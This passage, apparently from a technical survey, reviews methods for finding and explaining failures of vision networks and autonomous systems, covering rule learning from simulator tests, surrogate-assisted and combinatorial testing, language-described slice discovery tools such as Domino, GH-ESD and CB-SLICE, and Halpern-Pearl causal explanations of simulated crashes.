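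HUDD had sorted the failing photographs into 31 clusters, and PaiR generated images for 27 of them. For comparison, NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for problems with several goals, reached 23 clusters. DeepNSGA-II, a version that stores varied images in an archive and regularly replaces its weakest candidates with random ones, reached 26. PaiR's images were far more varied than NSGA-II's on all three networks, but its lead over DeepNSGA-II was small. By the end of the search, the two had similar diversity on the head-pose networks, and PaiR was ahead only on the landmark network. However, PaiR put more of its images inside the head-pose clusters, which gives the rule learner more examples to learn from.

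SEDE found no failing images in one of the 27 clusters, so only the other 26 have a rule. To check each rule, the researchers generated 500 new images, choosing every setting at random from the range the rule allows. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on 500 random simulated images.

| Network | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy inside the rules | Drop, in percentage points |
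|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 7.2 to 80.8 |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 18.6 to 51.2 |
| Facial landmarks, IEE-Faces | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 4.0 to 41.2 |

The paper reports an accuracy drop of "up to 80%", meaning 80 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 6.2%, a relative drop of about 93%. Accuracy was significantly lower than on random images for 25 of the 26 rules. The exception was a landmark rule with a drop of 4 points.

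For 11 of the 17 head-pose rules, the network was still right more often than wrong on images that matched the rule. Most of these rules therefore describe conditions in which failure is much more likely than usual, and reading them as "the network fails when..." would overstate them. The experiment also did not measure recall, the share of the network's failures that the rules would catch.

In 20 of the 26 clusters, at least a quarter of the settings varied less than half as much as in random images. The researchers conclude that failures usually require a particular combination of values. The example of the turned head and the shadow fits this conclusion.

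There are some reasons for caution. All the head-pose photographs came from two people, one for training and one for testing, so every real head-pose failure that SEDE explained involved the same face. The landmark network got 80% of real test photographs right but only 43% of random simulated images, which suggests that some of its simulated failures have more to do with the simulator than with driving. Computing time is also a practical obstacle, since the three searches took about 80 hours per cluster with IEE-Faces and 400 with IEE-Humans.

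### Using rules to guide the search for failures

Learning rules is much simpler when every test runs in a simulator, because the learner can work directly from the simulator's settings and the pass or fail labels. Four years before SEDE, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* to make the testing itself more efficient. They searched for critical scenarios in an industrial driver-assistance system, such as high-speed collisions or near-collisions with pedestrians.

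The NSGAII-DT algorithm alternates between a genetic search, which runs some scenarios, and a decision tree, which divides the results into regions. The next round of the search concentrates on the regions with many critical scenarios, and the added data lets the tree divide those regions more precisely. NSGAII-DT found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the same kind of search without a tree. When the search ends, the tree's critical leaves also give the engineer a description of the conditions that lead to failure.

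A search that concentrates on known trouble may leave the rest of the space underexplored. *DeepHyperion* (2021) describes a search that instead tries to fill a whole map of feature values, so that no region with misbehaviour goes untested. NSGAII-DT's focus has another drawback for an engineer who wants rules, because a precise rule needs passing tests near the region's boundary as well as severe failures deep inside it.

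Any of these methods may need thousands of tests, and simulation is slow. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, mention a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day. One remedy is a surrogate, a fast model that learns from earlier tests to predict the outcomes of new ones. Of the 14 surrogate-based methods they reviewed, eight use the surrogate to estimate how a test would score, and only three use it to decide where to generate new tests. They recommend that researchers use surrogates to locate and repair faults as well as to find failures.

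### Failure models and spurious failures

Some tests fail for reasons other than a fault in the system. If a test points an aircraft's nose downwards and checks whether the autopilot climbs, it will fail however good the autopilot is. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call such failures spurious in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*. They occur when a test input is invalid or unrealistic. They waste testing time and make a system look worse than it is. Engineers often cannot exclude these inputs in advance because nobody has written down all the assumptions that a valid input must satisfy.

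Jodat and colleagues look for these assumptions by learning a failure model, a set of rules that predicts whether an input will pass or fail. They assume each test has a numerical score, which is negative for a failure and zero or more for a pass. Scores further from zero indicate clearer results. Their methods begin with random tests. If passes or failures are much rarer, the methods create more tests by interpolating between examples of the rarer kind, then run them to get their real scores.

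The surrogate-assisted method then generates new inputs and runs only those that the surrogate can't reliably label as a pass or a failure. Suppose the surrogate's average error is 2. If it predicts a score of 8, the true score probably lies between 6 and 10, so the method records a pass without running the test. If it predicts −1, the range is −3 to 1, which includes both failures and passes, so the method runs the test and retrains the surrogate with the result. Jodat and colleagues train seven kinds of surrogate and always use the one with the lowest current error. On the 12 fastest test subjects, this approach mislabelled 1.43% of the inputs on average, compared with 1.99% for the best single surrogate.

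The boundary-seeking methods run every test but choose inputs near the boundary between passing and failing. One fits a regression tree, which predicts a score for each leaf, and picks the leaves whose predictions are closest to zero on either side. It then samples within 5% of the thresholds on the branches that lead to those leaves, so for a threshold of 10, the next tests use values between 9.5 and 10.5. The other method fits a logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary through the input space, and picks tests close to it.

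In each case a rule learner called RIPPER turns the collected tests into rules. The researchers compared the methods on 16 subjects: a program that shares out network bandwidth and 15 requirements for five control-system models from Lockheed Martin, including an autopilot. They scored the rules on new random inputs.

| How the tests were chosen | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-assisted | 83% | 72% | 88% |
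| Boundary-seeking, regression tree | 78% | 64% | 85% |
| Boundary-seeking, logistic regression | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Random | 72% | 57% | 83% |

The surrogate-assisted method was significantly more accurate than random testing on 14 of the 16 subjects. The main gain was in precision. Random testing already caught most failures, but over 40% of the inputs that its rules marked as failing actually passed.

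The surrogate-assisted method found 2.3 times as many failures as its rivals, but Jodat and colleagues consider this comparison misleading because many of those failures may share a cause. They regard the accuracy of the rules, which improved by only 2% to 14%, as a more realistic measure.

To find the spurious failures, they selected rules whose matching tests all failed and removed any that followed logically from another rule. This left 56 rules for the autopilot and seven for the network program. They checked the autopilot rules against the handbook of the De Havilland Beaver, the aircraft in the model, and confirmed that 47 described spurious failures. In one of these, the nose points down and the throttle is almost closed for the first 300 seconds, so the aircraft cannot reach its target altitude. They could not settle the other nine, which may reflect real faults or assumptions that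 the handbook does not cover. A rule whose tests all fail is therefore only a candidate for a spurious failure, because a serious fault could produce the same pattern. Only someone who knows what the system is supposed to handle can tell the two apart.

A network engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved the other seven rules. Six of them set limits close to thresholds he already knew. The seventh, which was new to him, predicted failure when the combined traffic in the three highest-priority classes exceeded 75% of their combined maximum. The team then inspected the source code and confirmed that these classes take priority over the others, which explains why their total matters. The engineer said he could not have formulated this rule from his own tests and knowledge.

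The initial tests alone were enough to learn none of the 47 confirmed autopilot rules and only two of the seven network rules, so the choice of further tests mattered. However, the study covers conventional control and networking programs, so it provides only indirect evidence about neural networks. Aliashrafi Jodat's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, extends the work to autonomous driving and reports that the learned explanations change little even when the simulator gives inconsistent results.

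If engineers can state in advance what makes a test valid, they can discard invalid failures before explaining the rest. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, picks out the valid failures using rules in temporal logic, a notation for describing how signals change over time, and then groups them. This is quicker than learning the assumptions from data, but it catches only the kinds of invalid test that someone thought of.

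A failure model also has to be readable. Jodat and colleagues prefer rule learners to decision trees because trees can repeat the same branch in several places. In their comparison, trees produced 40% more rules. Their own rules average two or three variables. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) learns rules for when two driving systems behave differently, and allows at most 30 per run, which is still a lot for an engineer to read. Accuracy peaked at about 30 rules, and people make worse decisions when they have too many rules to absorb.

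### Testing every small combination of factors

In the methods so far, the engineer collects tests and then looks for a pattern. In combinatorial testing, the engineer plans the tests to cover all t-way combinations for some small t, which means that for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test.

The eight-image example has three pairs of factors and four combinations of values for each pair, which makes 12 two-way combinations. Tests 1, 4, 6 and 7 contain all 12, so four tests are enough. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 full combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every two-way combination. Such a test set is called a covering array.

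This is useful only if failures depend on a few factors at a time, as they usually do in ordinary software. According to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), existing studies suggest that interactions among six or fewer features trigger most software failures.

A covering array can reveal a failure without isolating the combination that causes it. Suppose the engineer has run only tests 1, 4, 6 and 7. Tests 4 and 7 fail, and only those two have a light angle of 70 degrees, so strong side light alone would explain all four results. The engineer then runs test 3, which has strong side light but neither a turned head nor glasses. It passes, which rules out side light alone. Tests 2 and 5 also pass, ruling out the other incorrect explanations, such as a turned head without glasses. The smallest combinations left are side light with a turned head and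 side light with glasses, the same two as in the rules. If the engineer cannot add tests later, a larger design called a locating array can distinguish the combinations from the start.

*BayesFLo* (2024) examines a real case from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One version contained a wrong constant that suppressed warnings, but only for a particular combination of three factors. A test set that covers every pair of factor settings might still miss that combination. *BayesFLo* also criticises two established methods for ranking suspicious combinations, because their scores are not probabilities. An engineer therefore cannot tell whether the top-ranked combination is almost certainly to blame or only the best of several weak candidates.

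Elimination works well for a wrong constant, which causes the same failure every time, but it is much riskier for a neural network. Suppose a network fails on 40% of the images with some combination of conditions, which is typical of the weaker SEDE rules. A single test has a 60% chance of passing and wrongly clearing that combination. With ten independent images per combination, the chance that all of them pass falls to about 0.6%, but this takes ten times as many tests. The engineer also has to divide continuous factors into a few values. If failures begin at 50 degrees and the engineer splits the range at 60, some of the failures will be in the "safe" group.

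This may help explain why researchers have been slow to use combinatorial methods to locate faults in AI systems. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, knew of no work that had done so. They describe a related use that looks promising, examining the combinations in the training data. A model trained on images of aircraft in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse in the south. The northern images covered a larger share of the southern pairs of conditions than the southern images did of the northern pairs.

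Lanus and Freeman also describe a more direct experiment. They leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. For satellite images of aircraft, they found that image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither. Retraining a model for every combination takes a lot of computation, but researchers can use it to link a triggering condition to a gap in the training data, which they cannot do with a failure rule alone.

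### What a rule can leave out

A rule can mention only the factors that the learner receives, usually the simulator's settings. For the cluster where SEDE found no failing images, the researchers suspect that the trigger was jewellery, which their simulator cannot draw. The simulator with 13 settings also produced no images for three of one head-pose network's ten clusters, whereas the simulator with 23 settings produced images for all 11 of the other network's clusters. An engineer who sees an empty cluster can at least tell that something is missing. A missing factor is harder to notice when it correlates with one of the simulator's settings. For example, if a simulator draws deeper wrinkles on older faces and has no separate wrinkle setting, the learner will produce a rule about age even when wrinkles cause the network's failures.

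*DeepHyperion* raises a broader objection to decision trees, which is that the settings that control a test may not capture the aspects of its behaviour that matter. For a driving system, "the other car cut in and then braked" may explain a crash better than any starting speed. *Dynasto* detects events like these in the recording of each failed test and groups the failures by the order of the events. Similarly, Jodat and colleagues found the rule about combined network traffic only because they had given the learner sums of traffic classes as well as the individual values. They tried all 247 possible sums and kept those that gave accurate rules.

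Correlated factors cause a different error, because one can replace another in a rule. Suppose the engineer has only tests 1, 2, 7 and 8 from the table, in which the head is turned whenever the light comes from the side. "Head turned more than 60 degrees", "light angle above 45 degrees" and the combination of both all have 100% precision and 100% recall. The learner will report one of them, and a slightly different set of tests could make it report another. No score calculated from these four tests can reveal whether it reported the wrong one. Test 5, with a turned head and no side light, shows that a turned head alone is not enough for a failure, and test 3 shows that side light alone is not enough either.

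## Describing groups of failures in words

Rule learners need a value for every factor in every test. Photographs from a test drive rarely come with these values, because nobody has recorded whether each pedestrian wore dark clothes or stood half behind a van. Without a simulator, an engineer also cannot recreate the scene and vary it. Slice discovery methods are meant for this situation. They look for slices, which are coherent subsets of the data, such as "pedestrians at dusk", on which a model does worse than elsewhere. Most of the recent methods also describe the slices in words.

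### Images and sentences in one space

Many of these methods use CLIP, a network trained on pairs of pictures and captions. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and places matching pictures and sentences close together. For example, a photograph of a snowy street is near the phrase "a street in the snow". A tool that finds a region of this space with many errors can therefore use nearby phrases to describe them. With clustering that doesn't use text, the engineer has to name the groups.

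Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented the first slice discovery method that writes its own descriptions. Domino embeds the images and then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. An image fits group Sⱼ well if this product is high:

P(Sⱼ) × P(z | Sⱼ) × P(y | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here z is the image's embedding, y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's prediction. If γ is zero, Domino groups images by appearance alone. Higher values make Domino more likely to group images on which the model made the same mistake.

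To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images, subtracts the average embedding of the most common class, and picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases. The average embedding of night-time photographs of aeroplanes lies close to "aeroplane", but subtracting the average aeroplane embedding leaves mostly "night".

The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings a kind of image was rare in training, and in others the training data had a misleading correlation or wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the name of the slice or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. The shared space helped Domino name slices more than it helped find them.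 On photographs, with models the researchers had actually trained, CLIP's embeddings located slices no better than those of BiT, a network trained without text.

### A fitting description can still be wrong

A description can fit every image in a slice without identifying a real weakness, just as the visible teeth in HUDD's clusters may have been harmless. If a detector misses 10 of 100 giraffes behind fences, and its average miss rate for giraffes is at least as high, an algorithm that returns only those 10 images will still make fences look like the problem.

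Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this happens. They showed 15 computer science students groups of images from an object detector's test set and asked them to describe where the detector underperformed. The groups came from Domino, a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or a random draw of errors. The researchers collected new images matching each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general.

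By this measure, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The number of images in a slice that fitted the description did not predict whether the description was correct. Three students described each slice, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the slices from the two tools. The researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching images for each, so the study provides little evidence about rare conditions.

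Some slices are not even clearly weak. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran Domino on a classifier that had to recognise a person in each of 202,599 celebrity photographs. The classifier's overall error rate was about 5.6%.

| Group | Images | Error rate | One of Domino's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
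| Slice 1 | 11,726 | 61.8% | "a photo of the vocalist person" |
| Slice 2 | 2,317 | 24.9% | "a fashion photo of a person" |
| Slice 3 | 3,344 | 5.0% | "a photo of a beauty person" |
| Slice 4 | 2,565 | 10.5% | "a postwar photo of a person" |
| Slice 5 | 2,307 | 17.6% | "a photo of a tennis person" |
| All other images | 180,340 | 1.5% | none |

Slice 3 has a lower error rate than the data as a whole. According to Gannamaneni and colleagues, this can happen because Domino uses the classifier's probabilities rather than a count of errors. However, slice 1 raises the overall error rate because it contains 64% of all the errors, and slice 3 still has more than three times the error rate of the images outside the five slices. A bigger problem with the descriptions is that none of Domino's phrases mention hats, although the classifier often failed on people wearing them.

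In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) evaluated the descriptions themselves and called the task language-based error explainability. Their methods divide images into easy and hard sets by the model's confidence, cluster each set separately, and look for sentences that fit a hard cluster better than the nearest easy one. A sentence counts as correct only if the model's performance on matching images is below the average by a set margin.

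One of their tests used a model that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained only on clear daytime images. On photographs taken in bad conditions, the methods often selected sentences about fog and rain. These sentences described the clusters accurately, but the model's performance did not fall by the required margin in fog and rain. It did fall by that margin at night, but the methods removed "taken at night" when comparing the clusters with easy ones, because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes. A simpler method that chose the best-fitting sentences without any comparison kept the phrase.

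### GH-ESD: propose a weakness, then check it

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reverses the usual order by starting with the descriptions. The method is for tasks such as object detection, where a model may miss one of ten cars in a photograph, so it examines individual objects and errors rather than whole images.

A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions that might be difficult, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, also writes captions for regions in a sample of the data, and the language model turns recurring features of these captions into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then checks every object against every hypothesis. GH-ESD takes the raw scores that this model gives to the answers "yes" and "no" and converts them into a match between 0 and 1:

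c = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

With raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is 0.88.

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as objects match it more closely. GH-ESD sorts the objects with a match above 0.5, slides a window along them, and fits a line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This filter rejected "very distant cars", for which errors showed no consistent trend. The result for "cars occluded severely by trees" was inconclusive because there were too few examples.

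Using only the steepest window makes the check rather lenient. For example, if five objects have matches from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector gets only the top two wrong, the slope is 30. The researchers tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It performed about equally well, with an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.77.

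For the evaluation, three vision researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 images and defined 21 weak slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices. On average, 73% of GH-ESD's ten best matches on the detection slices belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which searches combinations of short tags. Such tags cannot easily express relationships such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". GH-ESD reported 102 slices, and 74% of them were related to one of the researchers' slices, compared with 36% of the 3,666 slices that HiBug2 reported.

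These figures probably overstate GH-ESD's performance somewhat. The benchmark replaces every prediction outside the experts' slices with the correct answer, so fewer stray errors could seem to support a mistaken hypothesis than in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the hypotheses it had generated were related to the experts' slices. GH-ESD did worse on false alarms (64% of the top ten correct) than on missed objects (79%).

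Checking is essential because language models may be poor at predicting where vision models fail. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports that only 14 of 26 models correctly predicted whether they leaned more towards perception or reasoning than other models did, about as many as would by guessing. On average, the models expected to do better at reasoning tasks but did better at perception. GH-ESD concerns a different model's weaknesses, which may be easier or harder to guess than a model's own.

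### CB-SLICE: use the model's own concepts

CLIP or a language model may describe an image in terms that had nothing to do with the tested model's answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size and the background, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the class is wrong, either a concept was wrong or the model combined correct concepts badly.

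CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified images and finds the concepts that most affect the answer. For each concept i, it sets the predicted value to 0 and then to 1, and measures how far the class probabilities move:

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1, ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8 and "waterbird" a probability of 0.7. Setting the concept to 0 lowers "waterbird" to 0.3, and setting it to 1 raises it to 0.8. The two divergences are then 0.339 and 0.026, and T is 0.2 × 0.339 + 0.8 × 0.026, or about 0.09.

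The weights can rank a high-confidence mistake below a lower-confidence one that matters less. If the model assigns 99% probability to a concept that is absent, the correction that would fix the answer gets a weight of only 0.01.

CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by the remaining concepts, so that the images in each slice share both their true and their predicted concept values. Finally, it changes each concept again and describes the slice by the concepts whose change would move an image out of it.

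The researchers compared the tools on four datasets, each with two known weak slices. The table shows the results for concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together. "Top ten" is the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known slice, and "whole slice" is the share of all its images that do.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole slice | Domino, whole slice |
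|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83% | 62% | 76% | 24% |
| CelebA | 84% | 64% | 66% | 53% |
| MetaShift | 91% | 86% | 86% | 40% |
| MNIST-Sum | 100% | 41% | 95% | 2% |

CB-SLICE had a considerable advantage over Domino because the concept labels in every dataset included the attribute behind the known weakness, such as the background in Waterbirds. Domino had to find that attribute without such labels. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE needs complete and accurate concept labels. If the labels omit shadows, CB-SLICE cannot identify a shadow as the cause of a failure, and it may report another concept that the shadow affected.

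Its descriptions are still more informative than a phrase. In one Waterbirds slice, the model called land birds waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. Background alone could not explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other slices, every concept in the description was correct but the combination was rare. In the celebrity data, about 1.5% of men were blond and did not have a big nose, compared with 22% of women. An engineer would respond to the bird slice by improving how the model recognizes size, and to the celebrity slice by collecting more examples.

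The explanation applies only to the concept bottleneck model. An engineer whose product uses an ordinary network would have to train a second model for the analysis, and the two may fail for different reasons.

### Searching a list that people wrote in advance

The method of Gannamaneni and colleagues, published in February 2025, starts with the conditions that safety experts care about. They take these from the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For pedestrians, their list includes age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and occlusion. CLIP assigns a value for most of these to each pedestrian, and a search algorithm called SliceLine then checks every value and every pair of values. It ranks slices by this score:

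0.95 × (slice error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (images outside the slice / images inside it)

A slice with three times the average error scores 1.45 if it contains a tenth of the data, but −3.05 if it contains a hundredth. The smaller slice would need more than six times the average error to score above zero. The penalty for small size filters out slices whose high error is due to chance, but it also lowers the ranking of rare hazards.

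CLIP's labels contain mistakes, which blur the difference between groups. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark clothes and 10% of the others. If 80% of CLIP's "dark" labels and 90% of its "bright" labels are right, the engineer will see error rates of 26% and 12%. The method corrects for this with an estimate of each label's precision, which people obtain by checking 60 examples:

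corrected error = (0.26 × 0.9 − 0.12 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.30

On the celebrity photographs, which have human labels for comparison, the classifier's true error rate for women wearing hats was 69%. CLIP's labels alone gave an estimate of 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with hats and no beard, the correction overshot, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%. The method's top seven slices included the six worst according to the human labels.

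The driving results show the typical error more clearly. For a detector tested on BDD100k, a set of American driving scenes, all five of the top slices included "not blurry", although sharp images are unlikely to be harder for a detector. Only 48% of CLIP's "not blurry" labels and 71% of its "blurry" labels were right on this dataset. With these values, the formula divides by 0.19, which multiplies any difference between the two groups by about five. For a railway model, the worst slice was young pedestrians with dark skin, with a corrected error rate of 100%. The performance drop reported beside it implies that the raw estimate was about 110% and was presumably capped.

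The correction also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's mistakes, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. On Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, dark skin appeared in all five of the weakest slices, but only 55% of CLIP's "dark skin" labels were right. If pedestrians in shadow are both harder to detect and more likely to receive that label, the method will attribute some of the shadow's effect to skin colour. The possible weakness on dark skin is serious enough to check with human labels.

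### Open-ended discovery or a fixed list

A fixed list is easier to use in a safety argument. It gives the engineer an error rate for every listed condition, including those that cause no trouble, and an assessor can compare the list with the conditions the system is meant to handle. But the method found the problem with hats only because "wearing hat" was on the list. GH-ESD identified suitcases that will not close as a source of errors, a condition few engineers would think to list.

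Open-ended methods can find such failures, but they also produce more false leads. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this open-ended approach further by using reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to generate increasingly detailed questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. They argue that people who look for weaknesses by hand tend to notice prominent objects and overlook subtle details.

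GH-ESD's results suggest that the two approaches work best together. When hypotheses came only from the language model's general knowledge, 62% of the top ten matches belonged to the right slice. The figure was 21% when hypotheses came only from the data, and 73% when the two sources were combined. An engineer could similarly use open-ended discovery to extend the fixed list, then measure every entry on fresh images.

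*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool that lets engineers investigate their own suspicions about an object detector. It clusters the detector's errors, uses language models to explain each cluster, and lets the user search those explanations. Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving tried it and mostly liked it, although two found the explanations superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. One was that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely problem was that the towels and pillows hid part of the dog.

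One specialist wondered whether snow affected a car detector and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting slice had a precision of 38% and a recall of 27%, compared with about 80% and 78% overall. These figures rest on only five false alarms, eight missed cars and, by implication, three correct detections. The search also covers only failures, to which VISLIX adds correct detections that lie close to them in its embedding space. The slice may therefore leave out many cars in the snow that the detector found easily, whereas a fair test would count every car in the snow.

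### Why a description is still a correlation

Suppose the engineer does that count and finds that the detector misses 30% of cars in the snow and 10% of other cars. Snow is a reliable warning sign, but, like a correlated factor in a failure rule, it may not be the cause. If the detector misses these cars because of the grey light on snowy days, extra training images of snow in bright sunshine will not help much. More photographs of snow in the same grey light cannot show whether the snow or the light is the cause.

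Even a better description may not identify the cause of the errors. GH-ESD's trend test shows that errors increase as the match to a sentence gets closer, but a factor the sentence does not mention may increase along with both. Training results are also only indirect evidence of a cause. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. This suggests that the matching images were useful training examples, but it does not establish that the person in front of the bicycle caused the original errors, because such images may also show smaller bicycles or busier streets.

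CB-SLICE comes closer to a causal test because it changes a concept and recomputes the answer. If changing "medium size" to "not medium size" turns "waterbird" into "land bird", the model's prediction of that concept influenced the class. But because the change is made inside the model and the photograph stays the same, the test cannot show whether the model misjudged the bird's size because of the lake, the distance or the bird's pose. To find out, the engineer has to vary those factors in the scene and rerun the model.

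## Which parts of a scene are enough to cause a failure

Clusters, rules and slice descriptions summarise what many failures have in common. An engineer investigating a single crash wants to know which obstacles in that scene contributed to it. The scene may contain 15 obstacles, most of them probably irrelevant. In a simulator, the engineer can remove some of them and run the scene again, but the result is easy to misinterpret because the most obvious definition of a cause gives wrong answers.

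### Why "without A, no B" is too simple

The obvious definition is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) considers two versions of a story in which two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest and it burns down. If both matches are needed to burn the forest, each passes the but-for test for being a cause, because there would have been no fire without it. But if either match is enough, the forest would still have burned down without the other. Neither match then passes, so the fire has no cause by this test.

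Halpern and Pearl solve this by applying the test in a slightly different situation, which they call a contingency. If the second arsonist had not lit a match, the fire would have depended on the first arsonist's match, so that match counts as a cause. The second match counts for the same reason. They also require a cause to contain nothing superfluous, since otherwise "lighting a match and sneezing" would be a cause of the fire.

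Without some limit on contingencies, though, too many things become causes. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle anyway. If the analyst imagines that Billy did not throw, Suzy's throw correctly becomes a cause. But if the analyst may also imagine that Suzy did not throw, Billy's throw becomes a cause too, although his stone did not break the bottle.

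Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with this by adding variables for whose stone hits the intact bottle, and by letting the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's stone did not hit the intact bottle. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If the analyst removes Billy's throw instead, the bottle shatters whatever else stays fixed, so his throw was not a cause.

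This restriction changes the verdict on the arsonists. Since both matches were lit, the analyst can no longer imagine one unlit while testing the other. The cause is now both matches together, and each is only part of it. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and judges definitions by how useful they are. The choice between these two verdicts makes little practical difference for crashes. Yaacov and colleagues use the 2015 definition but call each part of a cause a cause.

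### A causal model of one crash

Elimelech and colleagues apply these ideas to the simulated car that has to reach the end of a track without hitting anything. Their causal model has a variable for each obstacle, set to 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if the analyst has removed it. Another variable, O, is 1 if a rerun ends in the same type of failure as the original run and 0 if it ends in any other way, including success.

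The analyst picks a combination of obstacles, runs the simulator and compares the result with the original crash, without having to write an equation for how the obstacles determine O. The method comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers black out pixels to find a small set of visible pixels that still produces the original label.

A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that meets two conditions:

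- With only these obstacles on the track, the car fails in the same way as before.
- No smaller selection from the set is enough to produce that failure.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the car hits obstacle 6. The car still hits it when only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are on the track, but no smaller subset of these three reproduces the crash. Obstacles 3 and 5 presumably steer the car towards obstacle 6.

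The same crash has another sufficient explanation, obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Obstacles 1 and 3 are like the arsonists when one match is enough, so the car still crashes in the same way if the analyst removes obstacle 3 from the original scene. An engineer who saw only the explanation with obstacle 3 might expect its removal to prevent the crash. To prevent it, the engineer needs a necessary explanation, which is a minimal set of elements whose removal stops the failure.

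### What changes when the system moves

A moving car may crash before it has observed every obstacle, so Elimelech and colleagues allow only observed obstacles in an explanation. The simulator has to record which obstacles the car observed. Their basic search switches these on and off and leaves the unobserved ones in place. If the car gets past the original crash site in a rerun and hits an obstacle further along, the search counts this as a different failure and rejects that combination of obstacles.

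An analyst can remove an obstacle from a scene but cannot remove the track's width or shape, because every track must have both. The obstacles' positions are also relative to the track, so changing its curve would move them too, and a model with only obstacles and an outcome cannot represent that dependence. Elimelech and colleagues keep global parameters such as the track's width and shape at their original values. Every explanation is therefore implicitly limited to that track. A sharp bend may have contributed more to the crash than any obstacle, but it can never appear in the explanation. Fog and low light also affect the whole scene, so they would probably count as global parameters too. Failure rules are better suited to such conditions.

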